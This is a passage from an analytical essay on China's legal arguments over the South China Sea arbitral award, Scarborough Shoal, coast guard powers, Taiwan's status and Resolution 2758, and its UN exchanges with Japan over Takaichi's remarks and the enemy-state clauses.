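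The society had a stronger argument over Article 121. The treaty does not mention a stable community or exclude extractive industry, and several scholars with no ties to Beijing also think the arbitrators added too much to the text. The hardest case is Itu Aba, the largest natural island in the Spratlys, which has freshwater wells. Taiwan, which has held it for decades, also rejected the award. A future tribunal might well read the article more generously. This decision would still bind China, because a judgment can bind the parties even if it is wrong.

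### Which governments support the award

Before the ruling, China's Foreign Ministry claimed the support of more than 60 countries but did not publish a list. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of a Washington think tank, checked 65 countries that China appeared to include and found that 31 had publicly confirmed their support. AMTI also found that 41 countries had called the coming award legally binding.

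AMTI has tracked official positions on the 2016 award. In 2021, eight governments backed it and eight opposed it, Marquez reported in *34 nations back 2016 arbitral ruling* for the Philippine broadcaster GMA. Russia and Syria had moved from neutral statements to rejection. By January 2025, AMTI's *Arbitration Support Tracker* listed 27 governments that had called for the parties to respect the ruling, 17 that had made positive statements without calling for this, and eight that had rejected the ruling. France and Italy moved to full support in November 2022, followed by India, 14 European states and South Korea in 2023 and Norway in 2024. AMTI attributes the change to concern about international rules after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to a more active Philippine policy. Most of the world's governments have taken no position.

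On 12 July 2026, the award's tenth anniversary, 14 governments issued a joint statement calling it "final, legally binding, and definitive between China and the Philippines", as SunStar reported in *14 nations mark 10 years of SCS ruling, reject China's sweeping claims* (2026). The signatories were the United States, the Philippines, Australia, Britain, Canada, Estonia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, New Zealand, Romania and Slovenia. AMTI does not name the three Baltic states or Slovenia among the governments that changed position up to 2024. If it had not already counted them, the total would now be at least 31.

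The absentees matter as much. Japan was the only Asian signatory apart from the Philippines (The Irish Times, 2026), and ASEAN stayed out. Vietnam and Malaysia have their own disputes with China and stand to gain from the ruling, but seldom use it in their diplomacy. India and South Korea, which AMTI counts as supporters, did not sign.

China's Foreign Ministry called the award "a worthless piece of paper" in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), issued in reply to the 14. Much of the statement repeated the 2014 position that China had not consented, that UNCLOS does not cover land territory, and that China had excluded boundary disputes in 2006. The consent argument adds little to the opt-out argument, because China consented to compulsory settlement in 1996 and the remaining dispute is over how much of that consent it withdrew in 2006. The ministry asserted historic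 rights but did not mention the nine-dash line. It based China's EEZ and continental shelf on the "South China Sea Islands" taken together, much as the 2018 study had recommended.

The ministry also asked the 14 whether, if the award is the standard, they have given up the zones they claim around their own small islands. Some have not. Japan claims an EEZ around Okinotorishima, two tiny outcrops in the Philippine Sea that it has protected with concrete, and the United States claims one around uninhabited Pacific islands such as Howland and Baker. The award binds only the parties to the case, so these claims do not violate it, but they make it awkward for the two governments to present the tribunal's test as settled law. China, which rejects the award, has a similar problem, because in 2009 it told the United Nations that Okinotorishima was a rock with no right to an EEZ or continental shelf.

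The ministry responded differently to Japan. Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi had said in his *Statement by the Foreign Minister* (2026) that both parties were required to comply. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Japanese Foreign Minister's Statement* (2026), a spokesperson replied that Japan was in no position to judge and raised its conduct in the Second World War, but did not address Motegi's legal point.

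### Rules for the coast guard

In 2018 Beijing moved the China Coast Guard from the civilian government to the People's Armed Police, which, like the PLA, answers to the CMC. The Coast Guard Law, passed in January 2021, took effect on 1 February. It authorises officers to board and inspect foreign ships, demolish structures that foreigners have built on reefs China claims, and declare temporary zones that other vessels may not enter. When foreigners infringe China's sovereignty or its rights at sea, the coast guard may use "all necessary measures", including weapons. Separate articles set out when crews may fire hand-held weapons and when they may use guns mounted on ships or aircraft.

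These powers apply in "maritime areas under Chinese jurisdiction". Japan's Ministry of Defense objects in *The Coast Guard Law of the People's Republic of China* that the law never defines this phrase. A 2020 draft defined it as inland and territorial waters, the contiguous zone, the EEZ, the continental shelf and "all other" sea areas under Chinese jurisdiction, but the legislature removed the definition. Neither a coast guard captain nor the foreign crew he stops can tell from the law whether it covers the whole area inside the nine-dash line.

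Hua Chunying, then a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said the law was in line with international practice, according to MarineLink's *China Authorizes Coast Guard to Fire on Foreign Vessels if Needed*. That is partly true, since many countries arm their coast guards and regulate when they may shoot. AMTI's *Force Majeure* notes that South Korea allows its officers to use firearms on grounds of national security, while Vietnam's published laws do not make clear whether its coast guard may use force to defend sovereignty. China's law stands out because it authorises the use of weapons to defend disputed rights over an undefined area.

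In a 1999 case over the tanker *Saiga*, the law of the sea tribunal held that officers enforcing the law at sea must avoid force as far as possible and use no more than is reasonable and necessary. Suriname called it law enforcement when its patrol boats ordered an oil rig out of waters that Guyana also claimed, but in 2007 arbitrators found that the order was closer to a threat of military action, and unlawful. Calling conduct in disputed waters policing therefore does not settle how international law will treat it. A coast guard also may not board another state's warship, even in its own country's territorial sea, though UNCLOS allows that country to order the warship to leave.

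The coast guard's order on enforcement procedures took effect on 15 June 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that officers may detain foreigners suspected of breaking Chinese immigration rules, or of endangering national security or public order, for up to 30 days, and for up to 60 in "complicated cases". Beijing said the order would standardise procedure. Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said that May that people "have no need for concern as long as they have not done anything illicit" (Daily Express, 2024). The assurance means little to a Filipino fishing off his own coast, because Chinese law defines what is illicit. In an EEZ, the order also conflicts with Article 73 of UNCLOS, which forbids imprisonment for fishing offences unless the countries concerned have agreed to it, and requires the prompt release of arrested crews once bond is posted.

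So far these powers have worked mainly as a threat. *Rift deepens between the Philippines, China over South China Sea* (2026), a Reuters timeline published in The Straits Times, covers January 2025 to October 2026. It lists rammings and the use of water cannon and flares, but no detention of a Filipino fisherman and no Chinese vessel firing its guns at a Philippine one. PLA manuals would probably call this legal deterrence.

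The laws have also changed how Beijing describes a clash. In July 2026 Manila said that Chinese coast guards at Second Thomas Shoal had hit a Philippine sailor on the head with a wooden baton. According to Reuters, China said that two rubber boats from the grounded ship had rammed a Chinese patrol boat, and that the Philippine troops had then attacked law enforcement officers with oars and long poles. If the waters are Chinese and the coast guards are police, the sailor is a suspect who resisted them. The award classes the shoal as a low-tide elevation inside the Philippine EEZ, where China had no authority to police the resupply.

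### Scarborough Shoal

On 10 November 2024, two days after the Philippines enacted a law defining its own maritime zones, China published baselines around Scarborough Shoal. This was more careful than the nine-dash line, because the tribunal found that the shoal has a territorial sea and did not decide who owns it. China drew straight baselines, whereas UNCLOS uses the low-water line of the reef for atolls. The difference in area is slight for one small atoll, and the serious objection to the baselines is that the Philippines also claims the shoal.

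Ownership of the shoal is hard to settle. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, argued on 6 October 2026 that international treaties define Philippine territory and that the shoal lies outside those limits, according to an Egyptian news report. The 1898 treaty in which Spain ceded the Philippines to the United States does draw a line that leaves the shoal just outside. Manila relies on a second treaty, of 1900, in which Spain also gave up any islands of the archipelago beyond that line. Manila often adds that the shoal lies within 200 miles of Luzon, and so within its exclusive economic zone. That does not support its claim to the rocks, because such a zone gives a state rights over water and seabed but no title to land.

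China announced a national nature reserve at the shoal on 10 September 2025. *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026), a notice from U.S. Pacific Command's Counter-Lawfare Center, reports that China first used the reserve to keep vessels out in October 2025, and that in March 2026 it used sirens and speedboats to expel fishermen in a "clearing operation". The notice is one side's account, written to give American commanders legal arguments for their operations, a kind of work that PLA writers admire.

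The detailed rules came on 1 August 2026. According to *China issues measures for Huangyan Dao reserve prohibiting unauthorized fishing* (2026), in the Party-owned Global Times, they have 16 articles and prohibit fishing, mining and taking coral or giant clams without approval. Three civilian authorities and the coast guard issued them jointly. Xinhua's *China issues management rules for Huangyan Dao National Nature Reserve* (2026) adds that they set up routine patrols to investigate violations. Under the rules, a Filipino who fishes at the shoal is breaking a conservation rule as well as entering disputed waters, so the crew that chases him away can say it is protecting coral.

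International law allows an owner to regulate traditional fishing in order to conserve stocks. If China owned the shoal, a ban that kept out Chinese and Filipino boats alike would be hard to fault. But the phrase "without approval" lets officials license one nationality and refuse the other, which would violate the fishing rights that the tribunal recognised regardless of who owns the shoal. Britain tried something similar in 2010, when it declared a marine protected area around the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claims. In 2015, arbitrators under UNCLOS found that Britain had violated Mauritius's rights.

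Some Chinese evidence suggests that the reserve benefits the reef. A Ministry of Ecology and Environment survey, reported in Global Times' *227 reef-associated fish species recorded around China's Huangyan Dao over three years* (2026), found live coral cover averaging 30.1 per cent in shallow water, with no large-scale bleaching or disease, and credited the reserve with conservation results. China's coast guard controls access, so independent scientists would struggle to check these findings. Even if they are correct, they do not establish which government has the right to regulate the reef.

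China has also begun placing objects around the shoal. Between October 2025 and June 2026 Manila counted eight, including buoys, antennas and a large floating platform in the lagoon. Beijing said the platform was for scientific research and that such work was within its sovereign rights. Mischief Reef now has a runway and missiles, but Jay Tarriela, the Philippine coast guard's spokesman, recalled that in 1995 China described its first structures there as shelters for fishermen.

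The rules of 1 August came with naval and air exercises, a coast guard drill and a declaration that Manila's baselines around the shoal were "illegal and invalid". The Philippines had just deposited a chart of the shoal with the United Nations. In *China strengthens Huangyan Dao control through PLA, CCG drills, reserve rules* (2026), Global Times reporter Feng presented the Chinese measures as coordinated and quoted experts who saw them as a reply to the chart. This is about as close as public evidence comes to showing the PLA's idea of legal and military action under one plan in practice. Either the agencies timed their moves together or state media wanted readers to think so, but the evidence does not show who planned them.

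On 27 September the coast guard rehearsed the whole procedure in a drill. Crews identified a mock intruder, warned it and used water cannon, and in other scenarios boarded a ship and towed one away, according to Global Times' *China Coast Guard holds law-enforcement drill near Huangyan Dao* (2026). Drones filmed the drill, and an officer said such footage would document improper conduct by foreign vessels. A month later the coast guard described its patrols as both law enforcement and "a necessary countermeasure" against Philippine provocations, according to Global Times' *China Coast Guard conducts law-enforcement patrols in the territorial sea*. These are different legal claims, because a state policing its own territorial sea does not need to justify its actions as countermeasures.

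### What China gained and lost

China's position at sea is stronger than it was in 2016. Filipino fishermen can approach Scarborough Shoal only as far as the Chinese coast guard allows. In the first week of January 2026, the Philippine Navy counted 41 Chinese vessels at four disputed features, including eight at Scarborough, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines* (2026). A navy spokesman called those numbers normal. Global Times claimed in September that Chinese control around Scarborough and Second Thomas now reached beyond 24 nautical miles. Control that far out would exceed any policing power that owning Scarborough could give China. An owner may regulate fishing out to 12 miles and enforce customs, immigration and similar rules out to 24. Beyond that, the water is part of the Philippine EEZ whoever owns the rocks. Beijing replies that both countries claim an EEZ there, which means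 rejecting the award again.

Some of China's control may exist mainly in announcements. China said its military and coast guard had patrolled the shoal on 29 November 2026. The Philippine armed forces replied that they had seen Chinese ships nearby but no coordinated activity, and accused Beijing of projecting "an illusion of presence, authority, and effective control", as the Daily Tribune reported in *AFP calls out China over alleged Scarborough Shoal patrols* (2026). Neither account has independent confirmation. Manila has a reason to dispute even a press release, because courts deciding who owns territory look at which state has acted as its government.

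Chinese writers such as Han reason the same way, and think that law increasingly rewards actual control. They probably overestimate how much control helps a legal claim. International judges normally disregard what a state does to improve its legal position after a dispute has taken shape. The Scarborough dispute had begun by 2012 at the latest, so the patrols, baselines and reserve that Beijing has introduced there since would carry little weight in court, particularly as Manila has protested each one. They matter more in negotiation, where Beijing can treat its control as the starting point. Beijing's habit of describing coercion as policing would also help it in a blockade of Taiwan.

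China's legal standing has suffered, but the consequences have been modest. More governments support the award every few years, and AMTI lists none that has moved towards Beijing since 2022. *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* (Bautista and Arugay, 2026) accepts that China has not complied, but argues that the ruling helped to make the law of the sea the region's main framework for contesting claims. Even Beijing now argues largely in terms of baselines, territorial seas and EEZs. International tribunals have cited the award, as the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs noted in its *DFA Statement on the Ninth Anniversary of the 2016 Arbitral Award* (2025). However, AMTI calls international pressure the only means of enforcing it, and China's neighbours apply very little.

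Beijing's larger losses have been strategic. Under President Ferdinand Marcos Jr, the Philippines has turned back towards the United States. In 2026 the two countries drilled near Scarborough Shoal in January, trained with Japan in February, and placed an anti-ship missile system in a province near Taiwan in May. China's conduct at sea probably did more to cause this shift than its rejection of the award, but the ruling gave Manila's partners a respectable legal reason to help.

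Beijing's defenders say that its measures have been restrained, that outside navies are the ones militarising the sea, and that Washington lectures others about a convention it has never ratified. The last point is accurate and makes the United States a less credible critic, but it does not affect the Philippine case, because Manila is a party to UNCLOS and won. Manila has meanwhile adopted some of the same methods, with its own maritime zones law, baselines and chart at the United Nations. Both countries' laws now cover the same few rocks. Only a court or a negotiated treaty could decide between them, and China refuses to submit the dispute to a court.

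## Taiwan and Japan: stating the grounds for force in advance

Beijing wrote most of its rules for the South China Sea after it had begun to drive other countries' boats out of disputed waters, whereas it has stated its legal case for using force over Taiwan in advance. The Nationalist government of the Republic of China (ROC) retreated to the island in 1949 after losing the civil war, and Taiwan, now a democracy, still officially uses that name. The PLA has not fought a major battle with Taiwan's forces since the Kinmen crisis of 1958. But a 2005 Chinese statute sets out when the state would use force, and officials have since developed further arguments aimed at foreign governments, shipping companies, Taiwanese politicians and Japan.

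### The Anti-Secession Law

China's legislature passed the Anti-Secession Law on 14 March 2005. Taiwan's president at the time, Chen Shui-bian of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), had declared that there was one country on each side of the Taiwan Strait. CSIS's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) gives the text in Chinese and English. Most of the law's ten articles concern peaceful unification. They promise Taiwan "a high degree of autonomy" and offer talks on an equal footing, including on the island's political status.

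Article 8 sets three conditions for using force, which it calls "non-peaceful means and other necessary measures", and any one of them is enough. The first is that secessionist forces have brought about Taiwan's separation in fact, "under any name or by any means". The second is that a major incident has occurred that would lead to separation. The third is that the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted".

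If Taiwan declared independence, outsiders could see that the first condition had been met, though the phrase "under any name" might also cover a new constitution. The second lets Beijing act before any separation has happened. Beijing could invoke the third without any action by Taiwan, by concluding that talks had no future. The State Council, China's cabinet, and the CMC decide whether a condition is met, carry out the measures and then report to the legislature's standing committee. China's constitution gives decisions on war to the legislature, but Article 8 does not use the word "war".

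The official English version says that the state "shall" use these means, which has led some readers to think the law obliges Beijing to attack. But the Chinese word is *de*, which in legal drafting normally means "may". The law therefore permits the leadership to attack and lets it decide when.

In Article 9, Beijing promises its utmost effort to protect civilians and foreigners in Taiwan. The law of armed conflict already requires much of this, but Beijing can cite the article to governments whose citizens live there.

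### Whether the ban on force applies

A domestic statute cannot make force lawful under international law, as Chinese writers say of the American Taiwan Relations Act. Beijing's answer is in Article 3 of its Anti-Secession Law, which calls unification "China's internal affair". The UN Charter forbids force in states' "international relations" and against "any state", but it does not stop a government from fighting rebels on its own territory. If Taiwan is Chinese territory, an invasion would resume a civil war, and foreign troops who helped Taipei without Beijing's consent would be intervening unlawfully.

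Beijing has a serious argument that Taiwan belongs to China. Japan ruled the island from 1895 to 1945. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the Allies said that it would return to the Republic of China. The Potsdam Proclamation of 1945 repeated the commitment, and Japan accepted the proclamation when it surrendered. In *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), the Foreign Ministry argues that the People's Republic replaced the government of the Republic of China in 1949 and inherited all its territory. A new government ordinarily does inherit the territory of the one it replaces in the same state.

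But here the old government survived and kept Taiwan, which the People's Republic has never ruled. In the 1951 San Francisco peace treaty, Japan gave up the island without saying who should receive it, and neither Chinese government signed. Some lawyers conclude that Taiwan's status is still undecided. Others think that decades of separate government have made it a state in practice, though Taipei has never formally claimed to be a new one.

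Even if Taiwan belongs to China, the ban on force could still bind Beijing. Many lawyers hold that the ban protects any territory with a stable government of its own, even if few states recognise that government. In 1950 neither Korean government accepted the other as legitimate, but the Security Council called North Korea's attack a breach of the peace. The General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations also forbids force across lines of demarcation such as armistice lines. China can reply that the two sides never agreed on such a line in the Taiwan Strait. No court has ruled on whether the ban protects Taiwan.

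### Resolution 2758

Beijing also relies on *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 (XXVI)* (1971). The General Assembly passed it on 25 October by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Recognizes People's Republic of China as Only Legitimate Representative*. The resolution's operative part is a single sentence that restores "all its rights" to the People's Republic, recognises its delegates as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations", and expels "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the Nationalist leader. The resolution does not mention Taiwan or define China's territory.

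According to the Foreign Ministry's paper, the resolution "solemnly confirms and fully embodies the one-China principle", which holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is its sole legal government. The ministry says the text leaves Taiwan out because the UN seats only the representatives of states and Taiwan is not a state, so it would have been wrong to name either the "Republic of China" or the "Taiwan authorities". This explanation assumes that Taiwan belongs to China, which is the point in dispute. The ministry also says that the resolution ruled out two Chinas, but by its own account the Assembly never voted on the American-backed draft that would have seated both governments.

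The ministry has better evidence in later UN practice. It quotes opinions in which the Secretariat's lawyers describe Taiwan as "a province of China with no separate status". UN officials follow that position, which helps to keep Taiwan out of UN bodies. But such opinions do not bind member states, and the General Assembly has no power to award territory. The resolution settled who sits in China's seat, but did not address whether Beijing may take the island by force.

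Parliamentarians in several democracies have begun to contest Beijing's reading of the resolution. *Written declaration No. 831*, signed by members of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), argues that the resolution neither addresses Taiwan's legal status nor excludes Taiwan from international forums, though the declaration represents only the views of those who signed it. Just Security, an American law journal, lists similar initiatives in the Czech, Australian, Dutch, European, Canadian and British parliaments.

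Governments have mostly moved the other way. The fullest count is by Herscovitch (2025), in *Five One-Chinas*, a study for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He classified the position of every UN member at the start of 2025:

| Position | UN members |
|---|---|
| Recognise the government in Taipei | 11 |
| Recognise Beijing, but only "acknowledge", "respect" or "take note of" its claim to Taiwan | 40 |
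| Accept that Taiwan is part of China, but not the full one-China principle | 23 |
| Endorse the one-China principle | 30 |
| Endorse the principle and support "reunification" without saying that it must be peaceful | 89 |

Counting China itself, 142 UN members accept that Taiwan is part of China and 119 endorse the one-China principle. Excluding China, 88 governments support Beijing's efforts at unification. The Economist's *Semantic strikes* used a narrower test and counted 70 governments that back "all" such efforts, most of which had adopted the wording within the previous 18 months. Beijing has also put its reading of Resolution 2758 into joint statements, including eight with seven countries in 2024, according to ASPI's *UN Resolution 2758 was never about Taiwan. Beijing just pretends it was*.

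The Foreign Ministry overstates this support. It says that 183 countries have relations with China "on the basis of the one-China principle", but Herscovitch found 63 governments that recognise Beijing without endorsing the principle.

A government that supports "all efforts" has not declared an invasion lawful, and it could later say that it meant lawful efforts. Nor can friendly governments waive the ban on force on Taiwan's behalf. The wording would matter more in the General Assembly. China would veto any Security Council resolution against it, and its opponents would then seek a General Assembly vote like that of March 2022, when 141 states condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A government that had signed Beijing's wording would have a reason to abstain. Herscovitch expects Beijing to claim that such governments had approved force in advance, but he allows that diplomatic success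 could instead make Beijing less inclined to fight. Even a favourable vote would not protect China from sanctions, because the 40 governments that only acknowledge its claim account for more than half of the world's economic output.

### A blockade presented as law enforcement

In the law of naval warfare, a blockade is an act of war. The state that imposes one must declare it, enforce it effectively and apply it to ships of all flags. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of another state's ports. Beijing could avoid the term by announcing customs or safety inspections in waters it calls its own and having the coast guard carry them out. Analysts call this option a quarantine. Beijing could then treat a captain who refused inspection as breaking Chinese law, and a foreign warship that escorted him as obstructing the police. The Coast Guard Law already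 provides the powers, and it does not define the "maritime areas under Chinese jurisdiction" to which it refers.

China tested part of this in June 2026. From 6 to 10 June its Ministry of Transport ran an enforcement operation east of Taiwan, which Xinhua's *China concludes maritime traffic enforcement operation* (2026) described as "fully exercising China's maritime administrative jurisdiction". Xinhua reported that officials had inspected 198 passing vessels and corrected violations on three, but it did not explain what an inspection involved. AFP's *China signals 'new normal' with coast guard patrols off Taiwan's east* (2026) reported that Taiwan's coast guard heard Chinese officers radio three cargo ships to ask about their crews and destinations, and that one of them, a Singapore-flagged container ship, complied. Many of the 198 inspections may have been only checks of the position signals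 that ships broadcast.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the operation a "sovereignty declaration" in *Never yielding an inch, fighting for every inch* (2026) and said it confirmed China's right to enforce the law in the waters around Taiwan. Taiwan's coast guard replied that Beijing has no sovereign rights there, according to Focus Taiwan's *CGA condemns China's maritime operations in waters east of Taiwan* (2026).

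Beijing's legal case for these patrols fails even if Taiwan is Chinese. The ships generally operated 74 to 124 nautical miles from Taiwan's coast, where a coastal state can have at most an EEZ. UNCLOS lets the state ask a ship there about its identity and ports of call if it has clear grounds to suspect a pollution offence, but gives it no general power to question cargo ships. Gregory Poling, AMTI's director, told AFP that Beijing appeared to be claiming rights "far beyond what is allowed by international law".

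China said it was responding to plans by Japan and the Philippines to negotiate a sea boundary east of Taiwan. It had grounds for a diplomatic protest, because Taiwan's coast would generate a maritime zone that might overlap with theirs. But a treaty between Tokyo and Manila could not bind China or reduce Taiwan's entitlement, so China did not need patrols to stop the talks.

Beijing's case would be stronger within the 24 miles where customs powers apply, and a state may normally close its own ports. But there is a precedent against Beijing when a rival government controls the ports. In June 1949 the Nationalists declared Communist-held mainland ports closed, and Washington refused to accept the order unless they maintained an effective blockade. Beijing could hardly object if other governments now applied the same rule to Taiwan.

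The patrols continued after the operation. In July a second group of coast guard ships replaced the first, and Ray Powell, who monitors Chinese activity at sea, called it "a new normal". Su Tzu-yun, a Taiwanese military analyst, told AFP that the radio checks were in effect a rehearsal for a blockade or quarantine. Taiwan counted 263 Chinese government vessels around its islands in June, excluding warships, up from 171 a year earlier, according to AFP's *Taiwan says 'significant' rise in China maritime activity near island* (2026). An anonymous Taiwanese official said that the aim was to stop supplies from reaching the island. The patrols have not done that, and the claim about their purpose is an inference. But shipping companies now have to choose between answering the radio and arguing with the coast guard. If most captains answer, Beijing can cite their answers as acceptance of its authority,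 without having fired a shot that Taiwan or Washington could call an armed attack.

China set an earlier precedent with air traffic. Chinese and Taiwanese aircraft long respected an unofficial median line down the Taiwan Strait. *Chapter 9 Taiwan* (2024), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how China unilaterally changed civilian flight paths there, breaking a 2015 commitment and weakening the line.

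### From Taiwan's status to Taiwan's politicians

In June 2024 China's highest court, its prosecutors and three ministries issued guidelines on punishing "diehard" supporters of Taiwan independence. The maximum penalty is death, and courts may try defendants in their absence. Yi-Chieh Chen's *From Political Targets to Technological Security* (2026), an analysis for a Swedish institute, identifies DPP politicians as the main targets.

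The best-known case involves Puma Shen, a DPP legislator who studies Chinese influence operations. Beijing sanctioned him in 2024, and the authorities in Chongqing opened a criminal investigation into him in 2025. According to Taipei Times' *China escalating use of lawfare against Taiwan* (2026), a US congressional commission called it the first case against a Taiwanese lawmaker under the guidelines and described a move from administrative sanctions to criminal prosecution. The investigation falls short of a prosecution, but it puts Shen at risk in any country that might hand him over to China.

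In PLA terms this resembles legal deterrence. But the American warnings to Iraqi generals concerned war crimes, whereas the guidelines punish people for a political position. The main UN treaty on civil rights, which China signed in 1998 but has never ratified, would protect peaceful advocacy of that position. Beijing's claim to jurisdiction over Shen, like the rest of its case, depends on Taiwan's status. Beijing could later cite its conviction of a senior Taiwanese official as proof of "secession" under Article 8. No Chinese official in these sources has proposed this, and Beijing might equally use prosecutions as a substitute for force.

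Two newer measures affect people with no role in politics. A law on ethnic unity, in force since July 2026, is meant partly to strengthen Taiwanese people's sense of belonging to the Chinese nation. Entry and exit rules that took effect on 15 September let officials examine travellers' private data and stop people from leaving China if they might endanger national or technological security. Taiwan's government has warned that engineers and other technology workers could be at particular risk.

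Yi-Chieh Chen found no case yet under the new travel rules but gives two earlier examples from the AI industry. In March 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly barred the founders of Manus, an AI company, from leaving the country while they reviewed its sale to Meta. The authorities also allegedly asked another firm, MiroMind, not to send its staff abroad. Neither example concerned Taiwan. She also cautions that Beijing did not necessarily design these measures as one plan, and a rule that protects Chinese technology can have that purpose alone.

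### The letters about Japan

In November 2025, a month after becoming Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could create a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under a 2015 law, that phrase means an armed attack on a country with close ties to Japan that endangers Japan's own survival, and such a situation allows Japanese forces to fight in collective self-defence.

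In *Letter dated 21 November 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2025), Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, protested to the Secretary-General that Takaichi had threatened force against China, in breach of the Charter, and had broken Japan's commitments on Taiwan. He recalled that Japan had used claims of self-defence to justify its invasion of north-east China in 1931. He wrote that an armed Japanese intervention in the Taiwan Strait "would be an act of aggression" and that China would "resolutely exercise its right of self-defence".

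Japan replied three days later in the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN's *Japan's position on China's statement against Japan* (2025). Its ambassador, Kazuyuki Yamazaki, rejected the claim that Japan would exercise self-defence "even in the absence of an armed attack", which Fu's letter had implied but not stated. Yamazaki did not say whether an attack on Taiwan alone would count as an armed attack that justified Japanese action. He also objected to China punishing Japan through trade, including in fish.

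A second Chinese letter followed on 1 December. China Daily (2025) reported Fu's argument that a policy linking Taiwan to Japan's survival could not be "exclusively defense-oriented". On 4 December the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN called the Chinese assertions "categorically unacceptable" and asked for dialogue.

Much of the exchange concerned a 1972 joint statement in which Japan said it "fully understands and respects" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. That falls short of agreeing with the position, but Japan also said it stood by Article 8 of the Potsdam Proclamation, which refers back to the Cairo promise to return the island. Beijing can therefore fairly say that Japan accepted more than most Western governments did. Japan did not accept that China could use force, and its letters repeated that it expects a peaceful solution.

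### Self-defence against an intervention that had not happened

Fu's statement was conditional and did not claim that China could already use force against Japan. He sent it for circulation to the General Assembly, whereas a state that has acted in self-defence must report to the Security Council. Governments often announce how they would treat a future attack, as NATO's founding treaty does. As worded, the letter does not claim a right of anticipatory self-defence, still less a right to preventive war.

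Fu's argument is weak because he calls the intervention aggression without first establishing how the fighting began. In Takaichi's scenario, China would already have used force against Taiwan. If that force were a lawful internal act, Japan would be attacking China and Fu would be right. If it were unlawful, Japan might be lawfully defending Taiwan, in which case China could not claim self-defence against Japan. Fu assumes that Taiwan is Chinese and that the ban on force therefore does not protect it, and Japan disputes at least the second point.

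The charge that Takaichi threatened force has the same problem. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. By that test, her remark was an unlawful threat only if Japan would have no right to intervene. Article 8 of the Anti-Secession Law would also be an unlawful threat by the same test if the ban on force protects Taiwan.

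Japan would also have trouble making its case. In *Nicaragua*, the court held that a state may act in collective self-defence only if the victim has declared itself under attack and asked for help. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an attack on a UN member, which Taiwan is not, and Japan does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Japan's case would be much stronger if China had also attacked American forces, and stronger still if Chinese missiles had hit bases in Japan.

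The letter also leaves "armed intervention" undefined. Under the 1974 definition, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory to attack a third state. American aircraft would probably fly from bases on Okinawa in a war over Taiwan, so Beijing could accuse Japan of aggression before any Japanese soldier fired. It could then argue that attacking those bases was self-defence. That would go well beyond the letter, because China would have to claim that an attack was imminent or already under way, and it usually condemns other states that strike first. Fu does not make that claim in the letter, but he already names Japan as the aggressor.

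### The "enemy state" clauses

On the day of Fu's letter, the Chinese embassy in Tokyo made a bolder argument on social media. It cited the UN Charter's "enemy state" clauses, written in 1945 about the countries the Allies were fighting. According to CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, the embassy said these clauses originally let the wartime victors take military measures without prior Security Council approval against a former Axis power that resumed aggressive policies. Fu's letter does not mention the clauses.

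The UN Charter's text gives China much less. Article 107 preserves action that the responsible governments took "as a result of" the Second World War. Article 53 exempts regional arrangements directed against renewed aggression by an enemy state, but China belongs to no such arrangement against Japan. Article 77 deals with territories taken from enemy states. Japan joined the UN in 1956 as a sovereign equal of the other members. In their 1978 peace treaty, China and Japan agreed to settle all disputes peacefully and to refrain from force.

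China itself voted in 1995 for a General Assembly resolution that called the clauses obsolete, and in 2005 the Assembly resolved to delete them. They remain because the amendment to delete them has not been completed. It needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Beijing is right that the clauses are still in the Charter, but that is weak support for attacking Japan under them.

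Some Chinese commentators have gone further than the embassy. Lyu, an expert quoted by CGTN, said that the Charter forbids Japan collective self-defence and that China could use the clauses to justify a counterattack. The first claim is wrong, because Article 51 recognises that right for every member. The limits on Japan come from its own constitution, which its government reinterpreted in 2014. As for the second, China wouldn't need the clauses, because it could defend itself against an unlawful Japanese attack under Article 51, like any other state. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, called the embassy's argument "totally unacceptable", according to Kyodo News' *China's UN enemy-clause claim 'unacceptable'*.

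The dispute reached the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, when Takaichi said the clauses "must be deleted", according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, *Japan's Leader Calls on U.N. to Drop 'Enemy State' Label*. Russia has also cited the clauses, to reject Japan's claim to the southern Kuril Islands. On 24 September China Military Online's *The "Enemy State Clauses" cannot and will not be removed* (2026), on the PLA's English-language site, attacked Takaichi's speech as "neo-militarism". On 28 September Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador, told the Assembly that the clauses "remain extremely relevant today", according to Xinhua's *UN Charter "enemy state clauses" should stay* (2026).

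Sun described the clauses as safeguards against militarism, and in Xinhua's account he did not claim a right to attack Japan. Global Times' *China defends UN 'enemy state clauses' amid Japan's re-militarization push* (2026) claimed that right for the former Allies, citing "exceptional authority" for preemptive military action. The most aggressive reading came from a newspaper and a television commentator, while the diplomats at the UN made narrower claims that were easier to defend. PLA manuals recommend pairing legal argument with publicity in this way, though no public evidence shows that anyone planned it here.

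Neither government had given way by November 2026. Reuters' *Japan's position on Taiwan has not changed, PM Takaichi says* reports that Takaichi, who attended a regional summit in Shenzhen, said on 19 November that there had been "absolutely no change" in Japan's position since 1972. By then China had restricted exports of critical minerals to Japan, banned its seafood and urged Chinese citizens not to travel there. Global Times' *Time for Takaichi to retract her erroneous 'survival-threatening situation' remarks* (2026) complained that she still would not discuss the scenario she had raised a year earlier, and demanded that she retract her remarks. Even if she did, the 2015 law would remain in force, and a later prime minister could reach the same conclusion without announcing it.

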